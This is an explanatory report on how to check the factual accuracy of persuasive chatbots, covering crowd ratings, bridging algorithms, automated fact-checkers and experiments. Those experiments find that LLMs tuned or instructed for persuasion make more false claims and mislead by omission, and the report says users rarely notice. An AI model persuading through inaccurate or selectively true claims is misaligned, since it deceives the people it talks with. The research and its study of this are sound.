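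Three professional fact-checkers rated the same articles after researching each one, for up to half an hour in the initial trial. All three put an article in the same category, such as "true" or "misleading", only 49% of the time, and their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62. This level of agreement gave the researchers a realistic standard for the crowd, since it would be odd to expect laypeople to agree with the professionals more closely than the professionals agreed with each other.

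The ratings of a politically balanced group of eight laypeople who could see the publisher came close to this standard, with a correlation of 0.58 to the fact-checkers' average. With 22 people, the correlation rose to 0.66. Given one article that most of the fact-checkers had called true and one that they had not, a crowd of 26 would give the true one a higher score 86% of the time. These people had done no research and spent an average of 36 seconds on each rating. Many of them were often wrong, but their errors partly cancelled out, as they do in Condorcet's theorem when p is above one half.

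The result also held up when Allen and colleagues varied the test. They replaced the fact-checkers with four experienced journalists, whose average scores correlated at 0.81 with those of the original three. The crowd also did better on an earlier set of headlines chosen by researchers than on Facebook's articles. Other experiments have found that fairly small groups of non-experts can be about as accurate as experts, according to *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*.

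In a tougher test in 2021, William Godel and colleagues had ordinary people and professional fact-checkers judge 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication, when there was little reliable coverage to check them against. Neither simple ways of combining the public's ratings nor machine-learning models that used those ratings did as well as the professionals.

Even in the more favourable study, the crowd often made mistakes. When Allen and colleagues used its scores to sort articles into true and not true, the sorting was right about 83% of the time for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% of the time for the rest. If a chatbot's arguments were about as hard to judge as the easier articles, this method would misclassify roughly one in six. The real figure could be higher or lower, because a claim about protein or student loans differs from a news headline.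 Readers can sometimes tell that a headline is false from its sensational tone or its publisher, but a common myth about diet may sound ordinary.

Still, this kind of check is cheap. At the study's rates, ten ratings of an article cost about $0.90, so checking all 170 counterarguments from the 2019 meat study would have cost about $150, and checking the 1,288 arguments about university fees about $1,160. Someone would first have to remove the arguments with no checkable claim, as Allen and colleagues did with 299 of the 796 articles Facebook supplied. A vote like this would be a good way for a small research team to decide which arguments an expert should look at first.

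The crowd's judgment also depends on who is in it. The study balanced Democrats and Republicans, two groups of similar size in the United States. Allen and colleagues warn that in other settings a majority could "certify untruths" about a smaller group, such as an ethnic minority. When judgments are averaged, members of that minority have little influence on the result, even if they know the facts well.

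### Requiring agreement across a divide

A *bridging* rule gives each side more power to object by approving a claim only if groups that usually disagree both support it. In the version of the earlier meat vote where 13 people believe that meat sits in the gut for years, suppose nine of them are vegetarians and four are meat eaters. The claim has a majority overall, but it would fail under a rule that required support from more than half of each group. The argument about processed meat would pass if its 14 votes came from eight vegetarians and six meat eaters.

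The largest test of this idea is Community Notes, on the social network X. Users write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. As *Trust the crowd* describes, a note appears on the post when a diverse group of users agrees that it is helpful. X launched the system in 2021 as Birdwatch, and YouTube began testing a similar one in 2024. In 2025, Meta announced that it was replacing its expert fact-checking programme with Community Notes, and TikTok launched a version called Footnotes.

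X does not ask users for their politics. Its published algorithm looks at how people have rated many notes and works out which raters tend to disagree. At its core is this equation:

```
predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness
                   + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)
```

The viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the program estimates from the ratings. The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs. If only one side likes a note, the last term therefore accounts for most of its good ratings. The helpfulness score determines whether a note appears, and a note needs good ratings from people on both sides to score high.

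The rule can reject true arguments. In the meat example, if the true argument about beef got its 12 votes from nine vegetarians and three meat eaters, bridging would reject it along with the myth. Something similar seems to happen often on X. In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, found that more than 90% of the notes written since 2021 had never appeared publicly, often because they had not attracted enough agreement.

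This is a bigger problem for a social network than for a chatbot. When a good note fails to appear, a misleading post stays up uncorrected, but a chatbot whose builder rejects a true argument can usually use another one. A builder could therefore use a strict bridging rule, and might already have suitable voters, as Chalaguine and colleagues did with their meat eaters and vegetarians.

It is harder to say how accurate the notes are. Helpfulness ratings reflect more than accuracy, since people may find a note helpful because it is clear or polite. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* found that people also give higher ratings to notes that link to unbiased sources. That is more reassuring than a liking for statistics, since a reader can follow a link, but the note may still describe its source incorrectly. *Trust the crowd* found that crowdsourced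 fact-checks reduced people's confidence in misinformation as much as expert ones did. This is good evidence that readers take crowdsourced fact-checks seriously, but an incorrect note could also change readers' minds.

Bridging also doesn't help when both sides believe the same myth. Meat eaters and vegetarians, for example, may disagree about what to eat but hold the same false beliefs about digestion.

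### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method for cases where most people are wrong but a minority knows the right answer. Each voter answers the question and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. The method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, even if it has less than half the votes.

The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect most others to say the same. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but can guess that many others will get it wrong. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group as a whole predicted.

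The same could happen with the claim about meat in the gut. Suppose 65% of voters believe it and, on average, predict that 85% of the group will agree. The other 35% know it is a myth, but also know how common the belief is, and predict that 65% will hold it. The average prediction for "true" is 0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 65%, or 78%, but only 65% chose it. "False" got 35% of the votes when the group had predicted 22%, so the method correctly picks "false".

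In tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, Prelec and his colleagues found that this method made fewer errors than a majority vote. It depends on the informed minority knowing that other people are mistaken. If they assume that everyone knows what they know, their predictions won't reveal the myth. The method also fails if nobody in the group knows the truth, which could easily happen in a small panel. If 5% of the population knows a fact, the chance that none of 20 randomly chosen voters knows it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

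## Why checking a chatbot's facts at scale is hard

Votes often fail to catch popular myths, so someone has to compare a chatbot's claims with evidence. People can do this for a fixed store of arguments, but an LLM writes new replies in every conversation, so only software can keep up. Most automated fact-checkers split a reply into separate claims, pick out the checkable ones, look for evidence, give each claim a verdict, and then block, rewrite or flag whatever fails.

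### One paragraph, step by step

Suppose an LLM chatbot is defending university fees in December 2026 and writes this invented paragraph:

> The maximum tuition fee in England is £9,535 a year, and eligible students can borrow all of it. Fees haven't put poorer students off. The share of them going to university has risen every year since fees went up to £9,000 in 2012. If the government abolished fees, universities would have to cut places, and poorer applicants would lose out first. It's only fair that people who benefit from a degree help to pay for it.

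The program first turns this into short statements that make sense on their own. It has to replace "them" with "poorer students" and keep words that affect whether the claim is true, such as "every year". The share has not risen every year, because it has been falling since 2022/23. But if the program shortened the claim to "the share has risen since 2012", the checker would approve a statement the chatbot never made, because the share is still higher than it was in 2012.

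Researchers have put more effort into splitting claims than into testing the splits, as Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics*. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to split claims for a separate checking program. Across six test settings, the two programs together averaged 71.4% in *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims. Guessing would score 50%.

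That study counts a claim as supported only if every part of it is supported. The rule is sensible, but it lets small errors build up. If a checker approves 95% of true parts, and its errors are independent, it will approve a true five-part claim only 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

Next, the program decides which statements are checkable. It should skip the last sentence of the paragraph, which is an opinion about fairness. The sentence about cutting places looks factual but is a forecast about a policy that no government has adopted, and "fees haven't put poorer students off" is a claim about cause and effect. A program that checks only simple facts will skip both, even though most of the paragraph's persuasive force comes from them, but a program that includes them may have to give a verdict without good evidence.

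A search for evidence can go wrong even with the simplest claim. A search for the maximum fee will easily find news reports giving £9,535, the figure for 2025/26, instead of the current £9,790. Unless the program compares dates, it will approve the old figure and may even link to a reputable source. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem with AI-written research reports. A source can support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

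The verdict depends partly on how the program groups and scores claims. In *DeepFact*, a sentence fails if any part of it does, so the wrong fee would make the sentence fail even though its statement about loans is correct. Other checkers give a score from 0 to 100, which lets them rate a claim as partly true, but someone has to choose a cutoff. With a cutoff of 50, an exaggeration that scores 55 passes.

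Finally, the program has to do something about doubtful claims. If it blocks the reply, the user gets nothing or a stock answer. If it has the LLM rewrite the reply, the new version needs checking too. If it only flags the claims, users have to judge them in the middle of an argument. A strict filter can also leave very little of a reply. *VERITYGATE* (2026) tested explanations that AI models wrote from structured data, such as a table of figures. With the cheapest of three models, 24.7% of the explanations contained no claim that the checker could verify, compared with 1.3% for the most expensive. The paper recommends a fixed template as one fallback. In the fees paragraph, a strict filter would leave a weak argument made up of only the student loans, the 2012 fee and the remark about fairness.

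### The size of the job

Chalaguine and Hunter's chatbot on university fees had a store of 1,288 arguments. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need about 107 hours, or just under three working weeks, to check them all. Extra users would add almost nothing to this work. At 12 arguments per conversation, 10,000 conversations would deliver 120,000 arguments, all from the store the reviewer had already read.

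The work of checking an LLM's facts grows with every conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), LLMs tried to change the political opinions of people in the UK and made an average of 5.6 checkable claims per conversation. At five minutes per claim, checking 10,000 conversations would take about 4,700 hours. An operator with that many conversations a day would need more than 600 full-time reviewers.

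The number of claims can also be much higher. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when the researchers told it to focus on facts and evidence. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40 per conversation. Some of the difference may be because programs divide text into claims in different ways.

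Software is far cheaper than 600 reviewers, but checking still tends to cost more than writing. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs write misleading articles and used an AI agent with web search to check them. Checking cost 3 to 169 times as much as writing. A large company could probably afford that, but a university team running a free vaccine chatbot might not.

Checking is expensive partly because a large model rereads the same long source for every claim. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a system for checking reviews of scientific papers, avoids this by dividing the work. An LLM lists the statements that need checking without reading the paper, and a cheaper model built for yes-or-no decisions checks those statements against the paper. This works when the evidence is in one known document. A political chatbot's claims could be about almost anything, so its checker would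 usually have to search for evidence first.

### How well checkers agree with professionals

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from 668,823 chatbot messages. A version of the same model with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted the 19% of claims rated 50 or below as inaccurate.

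To test this system, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to count the claims in 198 of the messages and rate their accuracy, then averaged the two people's answers. The software's results had a correlation with these averages of 0.84 for accuracy and 0.87 for the number of claims. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of numbers rise exactly in step.

These are good results. In the earlier study of crowd ratings, the three fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.62 with each other, although they were rating news articles, which may be harder. But even when the correlation is high, the verdict on a particular claim can be wrong.

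Suppose professionals score four messages at 30, 40, 60 and 80, and the software scores them at 45, 55, 75 and 95. The correlation is 1 because every software score is 15 points too high. But with a cutoff of 50, the software passes the message that the professionals scored at 40.

The researchers also compared averages for whole messages, which can hide mistakes about single claims. If a message contains one true claim and one false one, and the software rates the true one false and the false one true, the average stays the same.

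The choice of messages probably raised the correlation too. The researchers picked messages whose accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100, and messages that differ that much are easier to rank correctly. Most claims in the full collection scored fairly high, with an average of 77, so the correlation for a typical set of replies would probably be lower. All 198 messages also came from one version of GPT-4o, while the full study used many models.

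None of this matters much for comparing large groups of conversations, as Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to do. If the software overrates every group's accuracy equally, the differences between groups are still about right. But an operator deciding whether to block a reply needs to know how often the checker is wrong about individual claims.

### Tests of single verdicts

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. Fifteen LLMs had to match PolitiFact's label for each claim on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them with *macro F1*, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, it combines the share of the model's uses that were correct with the share of PolitiFact's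 uses that the model matched, then averages the results for the six labels.

| What the model could use | Result (macro F1) |
|---|---|
| Only what it had learned in training | About 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.06 higher on average |
| Web search, GPT-4o | 0.50 higher than without search |
| Web search, Google's Gemini models | Lower than without search |
| Summaries of PolitiFact's own articles | Up to 0.90 |

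The rating scale is strict, since a model that answers "True" instead of "Mostly true" is marked wrong. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the low scores in the first row are a poor guide to what current models can do unaided.

GPT-4o scored 0.90 when given nine summaries per claim, each with a PolitiFact verdict. In 98% of cases, one of those summaries covered the exact claim being checked. The score is less impressive as a result, because the model mostly had to find a professional's answer and repeat it. That is still useful against popular false arguments, which fact-checkers have often dealt with already, but much less useful against a statistic that a chatbot has just invented.

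*DeepFact* tested harder claims, from long AI-written reports on research questions. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues had PhD-level specialists check reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. The researchers had planted an error in four out of five of these claims, so the specialists must have been wrong about at least 24% of the planted errors. Checking one such claim properly can take hours, which may explain the low score.

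The specialists did much better when they judged disputes. When an AI checker disagreed with the existing verdict, it had to submit its evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. The team's AI checker beat SAFE, an older program that relies on short extracts from search results, by 27.5 percentage points.

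### What a 90% success rate means

Success rates vary so much between tests that no single figure fits every chatbot. Suppose, generously, that a checker is right about 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones, and that 19% of a chatbot's claims are false. Out of 1,000 claims, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 171 | 19 | 190 |
| True claims | 81 | 729 | 810 |
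| Total | 252 | 748 | 1,000 |

The checker catches most of the false claims, but 81 of its 252 flags (about a third) are mistaken, because true claims far outnumber false ones and give it more chances to flag one wrongly. If a chatbot made 25 claims per conversation, the checker would wrongly flag about two true claims in each conversation and miss one false claim in roughly every two conversations.

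The checker's flags become less reliable as the chatbot gets more accurate. If only 5% of the claims were false, the same checker would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Users who kept seeing warnings on true statements might reasonably start to ignore them.

The same arithmetic applies to the 19%, which came from an automated checker. A checker with these error rates would flag 19% of claims if only about 11% were false, because for every 1,000 claims it would catch 101 false ones and wrongly flag 89 true ones. Nobody knows whether the checker in Hackenburg's study had these error rates, so 11% isn't a better estimate, but it shows how far an apparently accurate checker's figure can be from the real one.

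### What a perfect checker would still miss

Even if a checker reads every source correctly and always draws the right verdict from the evidence it finds, several problems remain, because the evidence can be missing, mistaken or irrelevant.

The evidence doesn't settle whether tuition fees have put poorer students off, for example, or whether universities would cut places if fees were abolished. To judge the first claim, researchers would have to know how many poorer students would have applied without fees. They can compare England with Scotland, where most Scottish students pay no fees, but the two countries also differ in their schools, student support and number of university places. The second claim is even harder to judge, because it depends on how much public money would replace the fees.

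The operator then has to decide what the chatbot may do with unsettled claims. Banning them would remove much of what people legitimately argue about in politics, but allowing them would let the chatbot present one side of a scientific dispute, such as the one over violent video games, as though experts agreed. A better rule might be to let the chatbot use such a claim only if it mentions the disagreement, though this would make some arguments less persuasive.

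Some claims can be checked only by consulting an expert or seeing data that is not public. In *VEX-Bench*, the LLMs sometimes attributed invented claims to real institutions and government agencies, and the checking agent could not settle these claims on its own.

A verdict on a figure that can change, such as the maximum fee, needs an expiry date. Breaking news is hard to check for a different reason: there may be no reliable report yet, and the first reports may be wrong. DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news, since most of their claims were older than the models' evaluation.

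Checkers are also likely to do worse in languages with fewer reliable sources and professional fact-checks, but the research gives little idea of how much worse. DeVerna and colleagues left out 55 fact-checks in Spanish, one of the world's most widely used languages, because their software could not process them reliably. The participants in Hackenburg's study were all fluent English speakers in the UK.

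Sources also copy each other. If ten websites repeat a wrong number from the same press release, a checker may treat them as ten separate confirmations. The checker needs to trace the number back to where it first appeared, which takes longer than counting search results. Taking a vote among several checkers has a similar problem when they share a misconception.

Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, is the hardest problem for this kind of checking, because every claim can correctly pass. Costello and colleagues had an LLM argue for conspiracy theories and ranked the conversations by the average accuracy of the LLM's claims. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations, people's belief in the conspiracy rose by between 8 and 13 points out of 100, depending on the experiment. These conversations may still have contained some false claims, but the result fits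 the researchers' view that the LLM often misled people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

### Checking the reasoning as well

Visser, Lawrence and Reed (2020) proposed in *Reason-Checking Fake News* that people check the reasoning in news articles as well as the facts, because recognising fake news also depends on "critically assessing the reasoning and arguments provided in support of conclusions". A reason-checker looks at the step from the evidence to the conclusion, but a program that splits a text into separate claims loses that step.

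*Developing Misinformation Immunity* (Musi, Carmi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from January 2021. Amazon offered to help with the US COVID-19 vaccination programme just after Joe Biden became president. A social media post suggested that the company had waited so that Biden would get the credit instead of Donald Trump. The offer and its timing were real, but the timing alone doesn't show why Amazon waited.

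The fees paragraph has the same fault. Even if the share of poorer students had risen every year, this would not show that fees had put nobody off, because the share might have risen faster without fees. A reason-checker would identify the conclusion and its evidence, recognise the type of reasoning, and ask the standard questions for that type. For a claim about cause and effect, these include whether something else could explain the change. For possible cherry-picking, Musi and colleagues suggest asking whether the reported evidence is the only evidence available.

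Philosophers call these common types of reasoning *argumentation schemes*. Ciampaglia and Licato argue in *Fact-checking, False Narratives, and Argumentation Schemes* that these schemes could help software deal with misleading stories, which often leave out a crucial step of the argument. In the fees paragraph, the missing step is the assumption that a rise in participation after 2012 means fees did no harm. Once a program has written down that assumption, it can check it like any other claim.

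People seem to find judging an argument's reasoning harder than checking its facts. In *Experimenting with ChatGPT in the Teaching of Argumentative Writing*, Rocci and D'Agostino describe an exercise in which 15 students corrected opinion articles by ChatGPT. The students consistently fixed problems such as false references, but they varied much more in how they handled weak or irrelevant reasoning. Three did not notice that ChatGPT had rewritten the original article instead of arguing against it. The class was small and the exercise had design flaws, which the teachers acknowledge. Still, the difference is plausible, because almost any everyday argument leaves something out, which makes a flaw in reasoning harder to identify than a false reference.

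That would also make an automatic reason-checker prone to false alarms, like the models that flagged many harmless news previews. The best-known practical version, the Evidence Toolkit from Reed's research group and the BBC, leaves the judgement to people. It helps school pupils examine the arguments in news articles, and *Reason-Checking Fake News* (Plüss, 2020) reports that it went to more than 3,000 schools. *What Fake News Isn't* (Reed, 2019) reports that 68% of respondents said it helped them test the reliability of news, but this doesn't show that they became better at spotting bad reasoning.

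### Checking before the reply is sent

Chatbot operators can hold back a reply until a program has checked it, whereas fact-checkers on social media usually start work after people have seen a post. Checking claims with a web search may take too long for a live conversation, but comparing them with structured data is almost instant. On one processor core, *VERITYGATE* typically checked a set of 14 claims in about nine millionths of a second, so nearly all the wait came from the LLM writing the text.

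A chatbot that sticks to one subject could benefit most. Its operator could keep a dated table of the most common figures, such as the maximum fee and the share of poorer students at university, along with notes on common myths. The results with PolitiFact's articles suggest that LLMs can use such a collection well when it covers the claim. Many users will also raise the same points, so the operator could save each verdict and reuse it until it expires. Over time, this would restore some of the advantage of a fixed store, although the chatbot could still make claims that nobody had checked.

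Even an imperfect checker could make a large difference. In the example with 1,000 claims, blocking everything it flagged would raise the share of true claims from 81% to 97.5%. This would also block 81 true claims, but the chatbot could usually make its case with others. The operator could also send only the 252 flagged claims for a slower and more expensive check. Ideally, an expert would judge the difficult cases, since the specialists in *DeepFact* were much better at settling disputes than at working alone.

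Rechecking the flagged claims would not find the 19 false ones that had already passed. At that rate, a chatbot that made 56,000 claims a day would give users more than 1,000 false ones daily.

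## Experiments on whether more persuasive chatbots are less accurate

The automated checker in Hackenburg's 2025 study rated 19% of the LLMs' claims inaccurate. This is an average across chatbots that differed a lot in persuasiveness, because the researchers deliberately varied the models, their instructions and their training. Most of the changes that made a chatbot more persuasive also made it less accurate.

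### The 2025 experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults recruited through Prolific. They report 76,977 participants, but this counts people again if they joined more than one experiment. In total, 42,357 different people took part.

Each participant rated how much they agreed with a political position, on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained why. The 707 positions covered subjects such as immigration, healthcare and public sector pay, and were balanced between left and right. Most participants then had a typed conversation with one of 19 LLMs, which was instructed to move them towards the position, and rated their agreement again. They could stop after two exchanges without losing any pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

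A control group gave the same ratings without having a persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end. For example, if people who talked to an LLM averaged 60 and the control group averaged 51, the effect is nine points. People sometimes change an answer just because they have had time to think about it, and without a control group, researchers might credit the chatbot with that change. The trials of the chatbots on eating meat and university fees had no control group.

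In each conversation, the LLM received one of eight instructions at random:

| Instruction | What the LLM had to do |
|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as it could |
| Information | Give a lot of facts and evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar people |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own moral values |
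| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Choose freely from all of these strategies |

The information instruction worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic instruction, which moved them by 8.3. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points, and moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than simply telling the LLM to be persuasive. These two methods may still work when people use them, since being listened to may matter less when the listener is a computer program.

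LLMs given the information instruction also made the most checkable claims. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect among all the versions the researchers tested, and for 75% among models that AI companies had trained themselves.

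### Picking the reply most likely to persuade

In 2019, Chalaguine and colleagues kept the three counterarguments of each kind that got the most votes. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar with LLMs, but ranked the replies by how much they were likely to change someone's mind:

1. They took 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these to predict the change in opinion from the conversation so far. A model that scores replies like this is called a *reward model*.
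3. In new conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The reward model scored them all, and the chatbot sent only the one with the highest score.

The score did not depend on whether a reply was true. Choosing replies by this score added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for two Llama models, which anyone can download and modify. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. An operator with little money could therefore build a very persuasive chatbot. The gain was only 0.6 points for the AI companies' own models, possibly because each model's replies at a given turn were too similar for the choice to matter much.

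The share of accurate claims from the Llama models fell by 2.2 percentage points. The drop was small, but it came from a process that was not designed to produce false claims.

The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This made no clear difference to persuasion but raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, perhaps because many of those conversations came from GPT-4o, which was already more accurate than Llama. Training a chatbot on persuasive conversations therefore doesn't have to make it less accurate.

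### How far accuracy fell

The information instruction did much more damage. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time with the other instructions, but only 62% of the time when it had to use information. The supplement to the paper contains enough detail to compare all four models in the last of the three experiments. This table gives the change in each when the LLM received the information instruction instead of one of the other seven:

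| Model | Persuasive effect (points) | Claims per conversation | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | +1.9 | +8 | −5 |
| GPT-4.5 | +5.0 | +14 | −10 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | +3.5 | +18 | −16 |
| Grok-3 | +2.8 | +22 | −28 |

The more claims a model added, the more accuracy it lost. The gains in persuasion don't follow the same order. Grok-3 lost nearly three times as much accuracy as GPT-4.5, but its gain in persuasion was only about half as large, although chance could explain some of the differences in persuasion gains between models.

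One likely reason for the pattern is that an LLM asked for 25 facts about tuition fees runs out of well-known ones and moves on to details that it has learned poorly or makes up. But some of the fall in measured accuracy could come from the checker, because evidence for obscure claims is harder to find, and a checker that finds none may give a true claim a low score.

Training by the AI companies mattered too. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers believed the two versions were the same size and differed only in the later stages of their training. Newer, larger models were not always more accurate either. In the second experiment, about 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, compared with 17% for the much older GPT-3.5. In the third, though, GPT-4.5's figure was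 only 19%, so a gap of a few points between two models may not be meaningful. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their error rates are a poor guide to the accuracy of the models that have replaced them.

Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues looked at what happens when an operator does everything possible to persuade. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of LLM, instruction, training and personal information about the user. (Personal information made little difference by itself, adding less than half a point on average.)

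| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.1 points |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The percentages understate the difference in the number of inaccurate claims users would have heard. An average conversation contained about one inaccurate claim (16% of 5.6), while one of the most persuasive contained nearly seven (30% of 22.5), along with about three times as many accurate claims as the average conversation.

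These figures don't count paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. David Rand, a senior author on the paper, said in an article on AIhub that even arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well newer LLMs and people persuaded others in live typed conversations about ten political positions. It also measured how much of the LLMs' success came from the amount they wrote. The LLMs included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and all received the information instruction in these conversations. The control group chatted with an LLM about something unrelated to politics.

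The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, had chosen the ten positions themselves, and could win up to £1,000. Before a second round, 43 of them practised for about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations.

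| Persuader | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 14 |

Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

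The limits changed the length, the speed and the number of claims together, so this result alone can't show which of them mattered. Participants' ratings of their conversation partner suggest that information mattered. When the AI was limited, its scores for strong arguments and for teaching people something fell by about 12 points out of 100, while its scores for being enjoyable and making people feel understood fell by about half as much.

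Hackenburg and colleagues then compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect between the groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This suggests that inaccurate claims also helped to persuade people. The evidence isn't strong, because groups with many claims generally had many accurate claims too, and one or two unusual groups out of 13 could produce much of the gap between 89% and 75%.

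The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, so coached debaters must have made between four and five. Yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12, so either their claims were better chosen or they were doing something else that worked.

Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as closely to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones. An operator who relied on ratings or complaints would probably not find out that a chatbot was misinforming users.

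Some LLMs in the 2026 study were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. So a very persuasive chatbot isn't necessarily less accurate than the person it might replace.

### Voters and candidates

Voters often have firm opinions about well-known politicians. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned each participant to talk with an LLM that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

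The LLMs changed how people said they would vote. The table shows how many more people, in percentage points, chose a candidate after talking to an LLM that supported that candidate than after talking to one that supported the rival. The figures come from Lin and colleagues' supplement.

| Election | Candidate further to the left | Candidate further to the right |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris, 3.1 | Trump, 2.2 |
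| Canada | Carney, 8.4 | Poilievre, 9.8 |
| Poland | Trzaskowski, 9.5 | Nawrocki, 6.3 |

In all three countries, the LLMs made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right. Most of their claims were accurate, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven, so they make more errors on one side. An AI model checked the claims in this study too, and if it learned from similar text, it might share the same bias, which could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

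An operator who offered two rival campaigns the same chatbot on equal terms could therefore still give one side's voters more false claims. The average error rate would not show this, so an operator needs to measure accuracy separately for each position the chatbot defends.

Lin and colleagues also told some LLMs to avoid facts and evidence. This made them substantially less persuasive, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in Science. The effect on voting intentions was less consistent. In Canada, the share of people who said they would vote for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a normal conversation in his favour, but by only 2.5 points after one without facts. The restriction made no clear difference for Carney or for either candidate in Poland.

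### Outside a paid survey

All these participants had signed up for paid research, and they gave the chatbot more attention than it might get elsewhere. The median conversation about politics in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot, and those who did would probably be unusually interested in politics. Lin's participants also knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made some of them warier.

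Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their 2025 sample to match the UK population by age, sex and education, and got almost the same results. But reweighting can't show how people who avoid online surveys would have reacted.

The effects also faded. A month after their conversations with GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study kept 36% to 42% of the original change. In Lin's study, about a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Using a chatbot every week might renew the effect, but none of these experiments tested that.

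These limits apply more to the size of the persuasive effect than to the loss of accuracy. Someone who leaves after two messages hears fewer false claims, but the chatbot still has the same instructions and training. It's also unclear how many of the false claims participants came to believe, since the studies mainly measured attitudes, voting intentions and, in one 2026 experiment, donations to charity. A person might move eight points towards a policy while ignoring an invented statistic, or remember the statistic but forget the argument within a week.

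### Whether the false claims do the persuading

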